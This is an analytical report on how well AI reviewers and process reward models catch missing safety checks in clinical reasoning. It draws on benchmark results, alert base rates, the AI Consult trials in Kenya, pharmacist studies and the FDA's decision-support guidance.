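score = expert steps found in the reasoning / all expert steps

In the comparison condition, the judge had no expert steps. It estimated how many steps the question required and how many of them the reasoning contained.

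The judge's scores correlated with those of human experts at 0.68 to 0.87 when it had the expert steps, depending on which model had written the reasoning, but at 0.01 to 0.27 when it did not. Without the steps, the judge was also too generous, as one would expect from a judge that does not notice omissions. It gave the 12 models average scores of 0.82 to 0.91, whereas the experts gave them 0.45 to 0.76.

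The correlation may be strong partly because the human experts, as Zhou and colleagues describe it, checked for the same annotated steps as the judge. A correlation of total scores also doesn't show how often the judge notices that a particular check is missing or raises a false alarm. The score ignores anything the experts did not list, so a chain that includes every expert step but also adds naproxen would still get full marks.

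Still, the method lets a reviewer check for missing steps. The experts' steps for the woman with the swollen knee would presumably include ruling out infection. If a judge is asked whether chain B contains that step, it should have little trouble seeing that the step is missing.

The obstacle is that a live case comes without an expert's reasoning to use as a reference. If a physician had already worked through this woman's case step by step, her doctor would have little need for a model's reasoning or for a reviewer to check it. The reviewer could write its own reference, but it would leave out the same checks it overlooks now.

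### Writing the required checks down in advance

Although experts cannot write reasoning for every future patient, they can write down what a disease or a drug requires. *VeriDx* (Cao and Chen, 2026) does this for complex respiratory diagnoses, using disease profiles taken from guidelines. Each diagnosis a model considers creates obligations, such as doing a critical test or ruling out an alternative, and the system tracks whether each one is satisfied, violated or still unresolved. Cao and Chen found that many diagnostic errors were failures to meet an obligation earlier in the reasoning.

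A list for the woman with gout might look like this:

| What her details require | Chain A (naproxen) | Chain B (prednisolone) |
|---|---|---|
| Hot, swollen joint: rule out infection before treating gout | Missing | Missing |
| Warfarin: no NSAID | Violated | Met |
| eGFR of 28: no NSAID, and a reduced dose of any colchicine | Violated | Met |

With the first row, the reviewer would not have to think of infection unprompted. The row also requires the check to come before the treatment, which would settle their order. The reviewer would still need a rule about which step to flag, such as the first step that acts without the check. The other two rows would make the reviewer compare the drug with the patient's details, which the trained PRM appears to do very little.

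These benefits are an inference, though other work makes them plausible. Fox and colleagues found that judges of clinical notes did best when they decided separately whether each listed fact was present. In an exploratory search, Fox and colleagues also found that the winning prompt began by telling the judge to list the required content and then check for it. Chain A should benefit less than chain B, because a good reviewer can already connect the naproxen with the warfarin.

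A checklist has to be specific. The one in Ghafouri's experiment covered patient identity, clinical evidence, medication details, required checks and task completion, but it did not specify which checks a case required. It raised the judges' discrimination by only 0.02 to 0.06 compared with an instruction to examine each step, and the margins of error overlap. False alarms stayed at 6%.

Ghafouri also wrote a program that checks the full record against specific rules, for example, that the agent must look up the relevant laboratory result before ordering a drug. It caught all 38 runs with a skipped laboratory check. The original scoring program for these tasks, which checks answers and orders, passed all 38.

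The AI judges flagged 95% of those runs, despite the evidence that models overlook omissions. Some of this success came from a tendency to flag this kind of task whether or not it contained an error. The judges' discrimination for errors involving missing steps was at most 0.74, so they must also have flagged at least 21% of the correct counterparts. The omission was probably also easier to notice than the one in chain B, because an order for potassium makes it obvious that somebody should have measured potassium, and a log of actions shows whether anybody did.

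The program caught 71% of all the errors and a majority of the judges caught 87%. Together they caught 97%, because they missed different errors. For instance, the program found none of the wrong drug or test codes, while a majority of the judges found all of them. This result doesn't show how often the program would raise false alarms, because Ghafouri had used it to select the correct runs, so it could not flag any of them.

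In practice, longer checklists would produce more false alarms. Suppose a reviewer checks ten items and wrongly reports each as missing 2% of the time, independently of the others. It would then raise at least one false alarm in 18% of sound chains of reasoning (1 − 0.98¹⁰). With 20 items, it would do so in 33%.

A checklist score can also hide a serious omission among minor successes. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes work by Ismail and colleagues in which models met most of the low-stakes criteria, such as communication, but often omitted urgent referrals and warnings about contraindicated treatments. A chain that meets nine of ten items but omits the infected joint would score 90% on a plain count. The review therefore recommends capping the total score when a safety check is missing. This suggests giving a reviewer that warns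 clinicians a short list of checks whose omission could cause serious harm.

Someone would also have to decide what belongs on the list and keep it up to date. If it omitted infection, a clinician might even trust the reviewer's approval of chain B more because the reviewer had used a checklist.

### Naming the type of error

Most PRMs give each step a single probability of being correct. A typed verifier also estimates what kind of error a wrong step contains. Li, Burre and colleagues (*EVIGEN*, 2026) trained one to check the explanations a language model writes for predictions about patients, such as their risk of dying within a year.

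GPT-4o-mini was given copies of explanations treated as correct and corrupted three to seven steps in each. The errors were of five types: an invented clinical claim, an altered fact, a vague statement in place of a specific one, a wrong figure for how much a finding contributed to the prediction, and a citation of the wrong document. The verifier separated corrupted from correct steps with an AUROC of 0.978. When it flagged a step, it named the right type of error 88.2% of the time.

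The verifier's ability to judge natural explanations is much less certain. Li and colleagues had a model write ten explanations for each of 300 patients, without inserting errors, and ranked each set by the verifier's scores. A second AI judge then checked whether the reasoning followed from the quoted evidence. If the ranking were good, the share of explanations that passed this check should fall steadily from first place to tenth.

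| Verifier's rank | Share that passed the second judge |
|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 56.7% |
| 2 | 60.3% |
| 3 | 56.7% |
| 4 | 50.7% |
| 5 | 52.0% |
| 6 | 54.7% |
| 7 | 54.3% |
| 8 | 53.0% |
| 9 | 49.0% |
| 10 (worst) | 42.3% |

The verifier picked out the worst explanation fairly well. Explanations it ranked last passed 11.8 percentage points less often than the others (95% confidence interval 5.7 to 17.6). But those it ranked first passed only about two points more often than those it ranked seventh, so most of the ranking carried little information.

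This comparison is rough because no physician labelled the natural explanations, and the second judge may have been wrong and checked only part of what the verifier looks for. Li and colleagues describe the verifier as a preliminary screening tool, which seems fair. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that an AUROC of 0.978 on inserted errors carries over to natural ones. A high AUROC can hide a weakness even on inserted errors. The PRM of Zheng and colleagues also reached 0.978 across all steps but missed almost a third of the safety errors.

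None of the five types is a safety or context error. Li and colleagues deleted steps from some of the training examples to teach the verifier to detect missing content, but the verifier's overall score for an explanation does not include those judgments.

A typed verifier trained on safety errors could still be useful because it would allow a separate threshold for each error type. It might flag a possible safety error at a probability of 10% but a needless step only at 80%, which would confine the extra false alarms to the errors that matter most. Clinicians could also assess a warning more quickly if it named the missing check. Both advantages are inferences from the design, and Li and colleagues have not tested whether the labels help human readers.

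### Using several reviewers

A second reviewer helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first, so asking the same reviewer again achieves little. Zheng and colleagues had four prompted critics, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, judge 800 questions five times each. Combining the five answers changed PRMScore by less than one point for every critic. In Park and colleagues' study of moral arguments, repeated checks also kept missing the same omissions.

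Different models also miss many of the same errors. Ghafouri's six judges came from three model families, and combining them raised discrimination from 0.81 for the best single judge to about 0.85. The judges caught 84% of the errors on average. If their misses had been independent, a majority (at least four of the six) would have caught about 94%, but the actual figure was only 87%.

Majority voting can lower detection when most reviewers miss an error, because they outvote the few that notice it. Individual reviewers caught 49% of misreported values on average, but a majority vote caught only 35%. The same could easily happen with a missing safety check.

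An alternative is to warn the clinician if any reviewer objects. In Ghafouri's experiment, the six reviewers each flagged between 1% and 14% of the correct runs. Under this rule, the clinician would have been warned about at least 14% of the correct runs, and as many as 39% if no two reviewers flagged the same one.

A better design might give each reviewer a different job. Ghafouri's rule-checking program added more to the judges' verdicts than extra judges did, presumably because it worked differently. By the same reasoning, a separate safety reviewer should have its own list of checks and work from the patient's record before it reads the chain. Just calling a copy of the same model a safety reviewer would probably achieve much less.

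### Choosing among many answers

Zheng and colleagues used their process reward model (PRM) to choose among 64 reasoning chains. Weighting the votes by the PRM's scores added 0.24 to 1.10 percentage points, but using the PRM alone to select one chain did worse than a majority vote in five of six comparisons.

Suppose 30 chains reach answer A with an average score of 0.4, 25 reach B with an average of 0.6, and nine reach C, one of them with the highest score of all, 0.97. A majority vote gives A. A weighted vote, which adds up the scores for each answer, gives B, with 15 points against 12 for A. Taking the highest-scoring chain gives C.

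Choosing only the highest-scoring chain lowered accuracy most for Meerkat-8B on MedQA, from 75.8% under the majority vote to 70.1%. One likely reason is that the highest of 64 scores often belongs to a chain that the PRM has overrated. A chain that omits a needed check is likely to be overrated because every sentence in it may be true. A weighted vote reduces this problem because one overrated chain has little influence on the total.

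The gain from weighting is small for the effort of writing and scoring 64 chains, and it is only a gain in how often the final answer is right. An exam question about the woman's gout might well have prednisolone as its correct answer. A vote could then favor chain B whether or not it included an infection check, and that would count as a success in the experiment.

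## Use in clinical decision support

Clinical decision support is software that advises clinicians as they make decisions about a patient. The reasoning checked by an AI reviewer in such software would probably contain far fewer errors than in *MedPRMBench*, where half of the reasoning chains are corrupted, so a larger share of the reviewer's warnings would be false.

### When errors are rare

Suppose that 2% of the steps a reviewer reads are unsafe. Out of 1,000 steps, 20 are unsafe and 980 are sound. GPT-5.4 had the highest PRMScore of the 20 prompted critics that Zheng and colleagues tested for the revised version of their paper, though newer models have since replaced it. In chains with a safety error, it caught 86.0% of the wrong steps and accepted 75.1% of the correct ones. The trained PRM caught only 71.4% but accepted 95.9%. At those rates, the two would perform as follows:

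| Reviewer | Unsafe steps flagged (of 20) | Sound steps flagged (of 980) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 17 | 244 | 7% |
| Trained PRM | 14 | 40 | 26% |

GPT-5.4 finds about three more unsafe steps than the PRM, but somebody has to read about 200 more false warnings to get them.

Counting whole chains gives a much better result. The PRM flagged 92.3% of the corrupted chains and raised a false alarm in 2.0% of the clean ones. If 5% of chains contain an error, then out of 1,000 chains it flags 46 of the 50 faulty ones and 19 of the 950 sound ones, so about 71% of its alerts are right. Both calculations use the same formula:

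share of alerts that are right = *p* × *r* / (*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Here *p* is the share of steps or chains that are faulty, *r* is the share of faulty ones that the reviewer flags, and *f* is the share of sound ones that it flags.

The different assumed error rates, 2% of steps in one case and 5% of chains in the other, explain little of the gap between 26% and 71%. Corrupted chains in the benchmark have 9.6 steps on average, 3.3 of them wrong. If real errors clustered in the same way, 2% of steps would correspond to about 6% of chains (0.02 × 9.6 / 3.3), which is close to the assumed 5%.

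Part of the gap arises because a chain with several errors gives the reviewer several chances to find one. An alert about a whole chain also counts as right if any step is wrong, even if the reviewer objected to a correct step. Normand and colleagues found that the model in the NHS medication study flagged every patient who had a problem but identified the problems fully correctly in only 58.7% of those patients.

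The larger part comes from where the false alarms fall. The step calculation applies the PRM's false-alarm rate in chains with a safety error (4.1% of correct steps) to every correct step in the clinic. If the PRM flagged 4.1% of the steps in clean chains, which have about 8.4 steps each, around 30% of clean chains would contain a false alarm (1 − 0.959⁸·⁴). The actual figure is 2.0%. Most of its false alarms on steps therefore occur in faulty chains, perhaps because the PRM is more likely to flag a correct step when it is next to a wrong one.

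The 26% estimate is therefore too low if errors cluster in the same chains. Fifty faulty chains would contain about 165 wrong steps and 315 correct ones. The PRM would flag 118 of the wrong steps, 13 of the correct ones and at least 19 steps in clean chains, so up to 79% of its flags would be right.

But an error in a clinic may well be the only one in its chain, which gives the reviewer a single chance to catch it. In chain B of the gout case, for example, the only fault is the missing check for infection. At the PRM's code-attributed recall for safety errors (68.8%), the reviewer would flag about 34 of 50 such chains. The share of correct alerts falls only to about 64%, but the number of missed chains rises from four to 16.

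The result also depends heavily on how many chains are faulty:

| Share of chains with an error | Faulty chains flagged, per 1,000 chains | Sound chains flagged, per 1,000 chains | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 185 | 16 | 92% |
| 5% | 46 | 19 | 71% |
| 1% | 9 | 20 | 32% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 20 | 4% |

### How common errors are outside a benchmark

Nobody knows which row of that table would apply to a given clinic. Published error rates vary widely, mainly because researchers count different things as errors.

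In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), physicians rated the records of visits to clinics in Nairobi. The results imply that about 57% of visits without AI help contained a treatment error and 35% a diagnostic error, where an error meant a score of 1 or 2 on a five-point quality scale. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that senior pharmacists at a Shanghai hospital judged 62 of 213 outpatient prescriptions (29.1%) inappropriate, in most cases because the drug did not suit the recorded diagnosis. All these rates are far above 2%, but few of these errors would have caused the serious harm that defines a safety error.

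Those are clinicians' errors. *Performance Gaps and Optimization Strategies in Chinese Medical Large Language Models* (2026) breaks down the errors in language models' own medical answers by type. It covers ten models tested between June and December 2024 on MedBench, a collection of Chinese medical tasks. Omissions made up 39.7% of the 11,909 errors, ahead of faulty causal reasoning (17.1%) and invented content (16.1%).

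In complex reasoning tasks, omissions made up 96.3% of the errors. The abstract calls this share an omission rate, which makes it sound as if models left something out of nearly every answer. The article doesn't give a usable rate per answer, because it lists 891 as both the number of responses and the number of errors for these tasks.

The study also defined omissions broadly, counting any answer that left out even one point in the answer key. The printed example is a fairly full list of the signs of intestinal tuberculosis that leaves out anemia. The study supports the view that omissions are a common mistake for language models, but it gives little evidence of how often a model skips a check that protects a patient.

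The PRM's own rates could also change in a clinic, because a hospital's system would write its reasoning differently from the chains in the training data. Even a small rise in false alarms would matter. The version that Zheng and colleagues trained without physician review raised a false alarm in 5.6% of clean chains. If 5% of chains were faulty and the PRM flagged the same share of them, only 46% of alerts would be right.

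### Blocking, advising and sorting

The acceptable rate depends on what happens after a flag. The software can block the action, advise the clinician, or pass the case to a person to check later.

Blocking requires the highest precision, because every false alarm delays correct care. Even if 71% of alerts are right, nearly three in ten blocks would stop a sound chain of reasoning. The harm from a mistaken block depends on the treatment. The woman with the swollen knee loses little by waiting for prednisolone until somebody has checked the joint for infection, but delaying treatment for a confirmed clot in the lungs could kill. Blocking therefore seems defensible only for a short list of specific checks, and only when the record shows whether each check was done and the clinician can override the block. A PRM's estimate that step 4 is probably wrong is too vague to justify stopping a treatment.

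An adviser can be wrong more often, provided that the clinician can dismiss a bad warning in seconds. The clinician can easily check "Rule out infection before starting prednisolone" against the record, but would have to redo the review to assess a bare probability of 0.40 for step 4. At the step rates for GPT-5.4 above, the average chain would also produce more than two warnings, nearly all of them false, and the clinician would probably soon stop reading them.

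Recall matters most when cases are sorted for later review, because the person who checks the flagged cases usually won't see the others. In the example with 1,000 chains, the PRM would flag 65, and a human reviewer could find 46 of the 50 faulty chains by reading less than 7% of the total. To have a 95% chance of finding even one of the other four, a hospital would have to audit nearly 500 of the 935 unflagged chains. Sorting also takes time that some patients don't have, so it suits a weekly review of prescriptions better than a decision to start a steroid today.

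### AI Consult in Kenya

The most detailed field evidence comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have about three years of training, see most of its patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, is a prompted critic that reads the clinician's notes rather than a reasoning chain. Both main studies tested it with GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

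AI Consult runs in the background whenever the clinician finishes a field such as the diagnosis or the medicines. It returns a color, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern, and yellow marks advice that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge, but they can then continue without changing anything.

In early tests, the tool raised too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history. According to Korom and colleagues, these alerts were not unreasonable, but acting on all of them would have required too large a change in how the clinics worked, so Penda made the threshold for them more lenient. Missing vital signs still triggered a red alert.

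Korom and colleagues studied the introduction of the tool in 15 clinics in early 2025. Penda randomly gave about half of the clinicians access, and the tool ran silently for the rest. The two groups handled 39,579 visits (the abstract gives 39,849). A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which group each visit belonged to, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. During the main period, clinicians with the tool made 16.0% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 6.9 to 24.2) and 12.7% fewer treatment errors (6.8 to 18.3). Treatment errors occurred in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% of visits with it.

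OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study and took part in the analysis. The physicians saw only the written record, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes. The largest improvement (31.8%) was in history-taking, so some of the errors that disappeared may have been failures to write something down. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

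The physicians' ratings also give a rough test of the alerts. These are the shares of visits in which they found an error, by the last color the tool gave (or would have given, where it ran silently):

| Part of the visit | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Tests ordered | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

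For diagnosis and treatment, the order of the colors matched the physicians' judgement. But the physicians judged that a third of the treatments marked green contained an error, so a green mark was poor evidence that a treatment was sound.

For tests, the alert colors did not indicate whether a visit contained an error. A missed check would most often show up in this part of the visit, so the result fits the other evidence that models have trouble noticing omissions. The support is weak, however, because few visits ended with a red alert about tests and the physicians agreed only modestly on which visits contained an error (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29).

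The tool also missed individual errors. In one visit, a woman in the first three months of pregnancy received a medicine that is contraindicated at that stage, and AI Consult did not suggest a safer one. *MedPRMBench* would class this mistake as both a context error and a safety error. Another complaint describes a context error by the tool itself. A clinician reported getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and could not keep any medicine down.

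*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a later randomized trial, run in 16 of Penda's clinics between April and July 2025. The researchers assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77), but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial did not show a benefit. The adjustment reversed the difference, which is plausible because the groups were spread very unevenly across clinics. One clinic contributed 585 control patients and 90 patients in the AI group.

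Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any effect of the AI tool on treatment failure is probably modest, between 13 fewer and one more failure per 1,000 patients. The trial was too small to detect rare harms. Death or hospitalization occurred in 0.4% of the control group and 0.3% of the AI group, and simulations suggested that detecting a modest difference would take more than 100,000 patients. When experts reviewed the records of 2,000 visits, they were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate if the clinician had used the tool.

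### Ignored alerts

An alert helps only if the clinician acts on it. In the first weeks of the study by Korom and colleagues, visits ended with unresolved red alerts almost as often when clinicians could see the alerts as when they could not (35% to 40% of visits in both groups). Penda then fixed delays in the software, coached clinicians individually and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. Visits also took longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

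In the later trial, nobody added incentives to follow the tool. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts from it and rated 91.8% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The panel also judged whether the clinician's response was justified:

| What the clinician did with the advice | Alerts | Justified, according to the panel |
|---|---|---|
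| Followed it fully | 195 | 180 |
| Followed it in part | 573 | 86 |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 |

On this evidence, clinicians were nearly always wrong to disregard a red alert, though that conclusion may be too harsh. A panel that approves of most of the advice will tend to fault anyone who departs from it, and clinicians may have had reasons that are missing from the record. Still, the main problem with these alerts seems to have been that clinicians only partly acted on them.

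Older hospital alert systems, which apply fixed rules about doses and drug combinations, have had the opposite problem of raising too many false alerts. *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (2026) tested one that doctors and pharmacists had maintained for more than 20 years. On 100 real inpatient records, only 52.1% of its alerts were correct. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which physicians overrode as many as 95% of safety alerts.

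An override rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether the alerts were right. In the Shanghai study, pharmacists overrode 11 of 77 AI alerts, and ten of those overrides were correct. In Kenya, the panel approved of only 18 of 232 overrides. A vendor who reports that clinicians accept most alerts has shown that they trust the system, but not whether that trust is justified.

*Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* describes a pilot in a hospital emergency department where the system was safe to introduce, but clinicians used it less and less over four weeks.

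### Pharmacists and wrong advice

Liu, Ding and colleagues tested whether a language model helps pharmacists find faulty prescriptions. The model, Qwen3-14B, ran on the hospital's own computers and received the relevant sections of each drug's package insert. Two junior pharmacists reviewed 213 past prescriptions. One checked each prescription unaided, and the other checked it with the model's alerts.

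| Reviewer | Faulty prescriptions found (of 62) | Sound prescriptions wrongly flagged (of 151) |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist alone | 34 | 9 |
| AI alone | 62 | 15 |
| Pharmacist with AI | 61 | 5 |

The combination worked well, and the average time per prescription fell from 2.33 to 1.12 minutes, not counting the time the model took beforehand.

The study provides almost no evidence on safety and context errors, though, because the sample contained no contraindicated drugs or dangerous interactions. The system had no access to allergies, kidney function or earlier medicines, so it could not have detected that the woman with gout had an eGFR of 28. It could have detected that she was taking warfarin only if the drug was on the same prescription as the naproxen.

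The results also show that good performance can depend on errors being common. When 29.1% of prescriptions are faulty, about 80% of the model's alerts are right. Liu and colleagues calculate that this share would fall to 53% if 10% of prescriptions were faulty and to 35% if 5% were.

The pharmacists accepted five of the model's 15 false alarms, so wrong advice had some effect on them. These numbers are small, but a clinician who checks every alert carefully should accept very few false ones.

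A missed error could do more damage, because nothing prompts the pharmacist to look again. The study could not test this because the model flagged all 62 faulty prescriptions. The pharmacists spent half as long on each prescription, which is useful but becomes risky when the model is wrong. Liu and colleagues warn that busy pharmacists may rely on the alerts and look less closely at everything else.

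Ong and colleagues provide some evidence that bad advice can make people perform worse. In Singapore, six pharmacists reviewed 40 written cases containing 91 medication errors, with and without a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Pharmacists identified 61% of the errors with the system and 46% without it. For errors that could cause serious harm, pharmacists using the system identified 66% and the model alone identified 52%. The gain is uncertain because the overall difference between pharmacists with the system, pharmacists alone and the model alone was not statistically significant (p = 0.38).

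Dosing was the exception, with pharmacists finding 52% of the inappropriate doses on their own but only 43% with the system. Ong and colleagues suggest that the model lacked up-to-date dosing guidelines, and they cite an earlier study by Yu and colleagues in which inaccurate AI predictions made radiologists perform worse. The drop could also be due to chance, since there were so few cases. If it is real, an AI reviewer that is weak on one type of error may lead people to catch fewer errors of that type, even while it helps them catch more overall.

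Clinicians in Kenya have also received harmful AI advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) examined an earlier version of AI Consult and found that risks present in the clinician's first notes were fully resolved in only 8.0% of visits. Clinicians took up harmful and helpful advice at different rates, which the paper's summary gives as a reason for local safeguards.

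### The US rules

In 2016, the US Congress exempted some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets the exemption. The FDA issued the current text on 29 January 2026, replacing the version published on 6 January. Lawyers call exempt software "non-device" software and the rest "device" software, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026).

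The fourth condition, which matters most for an AI reviewer, is that the software must let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on it to diagnose or treat a patient. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs and, in plain language, how developers built and validated the algorithm. The National Law Review adds that the software should show relevant information about the patient, including what is known and unknown.

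A PRM that returns only a probability would struggle to meet this condition, and so would a critic instructed to return only plus and minus signs, as in *MedPRMBench*. A clinician can see that such a reviewer has flagged step 4 but not why. The clinician can better assess a warning that states the missing check and the facts that make it necessary, such as a hot, swollen knee and no record of an examination for infection.

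The absence of a warning is harder for a clinician to review than a warning. If the AI reviewer accepts chain B, the clinician sees no warning and has no basis to examine. One remedy would be for the reviewer to list the checks it made and those it could not make, for instance "warfarin: considered" and "joint infection: no information". Such a list goes further than the published summaries of the guidance, but it follows from the purpose of the condition, since clinicians rely on the absence of warnings as well as on warnings.

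The FDA's 2022 guidance treated software for time-critical decisions as failing the third condition, which concerns the kind of recommendation the software gives. The FDA now considers urgency under the fourth condition instead, because a clinician in a hurry may be unable to review the basis for the advice. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the overall approach is unchanged and notes that the FDA still has not explained which decisions count as time-critical. A possible joint infection calls for immediate referral, so an AI reviewer that warns about one might be regulated.

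The FDA will also consider how automated the software is, according to another article in the National Law Review. This would presumably count against a reviewer that blocks treatment. The new guidance is more relaxed about software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options, and the law firm Hooper Lundy reports that the FDA will not enforce its requirements for some of this software when the recommendation is clinically appropriate.

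Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA's guidance does not specifically mention artificial intelligence, although the agency's commissioner presented it as a way to promote innovation in that field. The FDA also issued the guidance without asking for public comment. The guidance leaves open how to treat a reviewer that checks another AI system's reasoning. If a clinician trusts a chain of reasoning because a reviewer has passed it, the reviewer's verdict becomes part of the basis for the recommendation, and the clinician would need some way to judge that verdict too.

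Exemption from device regulation doesn't show that an AI reviewer works. The fourth condition concerns whether a clinician can examine the advice, and a reviewer could explain every warning clearly while missing half of the skipped prerequisites. A hospital that buys exempt software must therefore itself ask for evidence of performance.

### What a buyer or regulator should ask for

An overall score is of little use for this purpose. The PRM in *MedPRMBench* caught 75.7% of wrong steps in corrupted chains but only 53.4% of prerequisite errors. A buyer should ask for recall by error type, calculated only on the steps with that error, with missing checks reported separately from dangerous acts. The number of errors behind each figure also matters. If a reviewer catches 70 of 100 safety errors in a test, its true recall could reasonably be anywhere from about 61% to 79%.

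The false alarm rate should be the share of error-free cases that the reviewer wrongly flags, because clinicians encounter false alarms case by case. For a clinician who sees 30 patients a day, a reviewer with a rate of 2.0% would raise about three false alarms a week, and one with a rate of 5.6% would raise more than eight. If a vendor quotes precision, the buyer also needs to know what share of the test cases contained an error, because the same reviewer's precision can be 92% or 4% depending on that share.

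Both figures should also come from the buyer's own records. Penda's silent mode is a good model. The AI reviewer checks real cases and the hospital stores its verdicts, but clinicians don't see them until somebody has compared them with physicians' verdicts. The physicians have to read unflagged cases as well as flagged ones, or the test cannot measure recall.

Testing an AI reviewer on naturally occurring errors takes a lot of physician time. If 5% of cases are faulty, physicians would have to read about 2,000 to find 100 faulty ones, and only some of those would be safety errors. It would take less time to measure false alarms on ordinary records and recall on copies with planted errors. The copies could include pairs that differ only in the patient's details, to test whether the reviewer takes those details into account.

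Small audits can be falsely reassuring. Before the studies described above, Penda's own team checked 100 outputs of the first AI Consult and found none unsafe. That result is compatible with a true rate of unsafe outputs of up to about 3%, and the later review of an early version found harmful advice.

The buyer should also find out which parts of the patient record the AI reviewer receives. A reviewer that isn't given allergies or kidney results cannot catch errors that depend on them, even if it scored well on a benchmark whose questions included those details.

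Tests of the reviewer alone leave out the clinicians who will use it. A trial with clinicians should deliberately include errors that the reviewer misses and sound steps that it flags, then compare the clinicians' performance with and without it. Neither pharmacist study was designed to do this. If clinicians find fewer of the missed errors with the reviewer than without it, the hospital needs to weigh that loss against any errors the reviewer catches.

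These results apply to one version of the software. Agweyu and colleagues describe their own trial as a benchmark for its time because models change so quickly. A newer model will often be better, but its balance of missed errors and false alarms may differ, so the old threshold may no longer be suitable. The contract should therefore require the vendor to announce changes to the model, the instructions or the threshold, and to repeat the local tests before clinicians see the new version.
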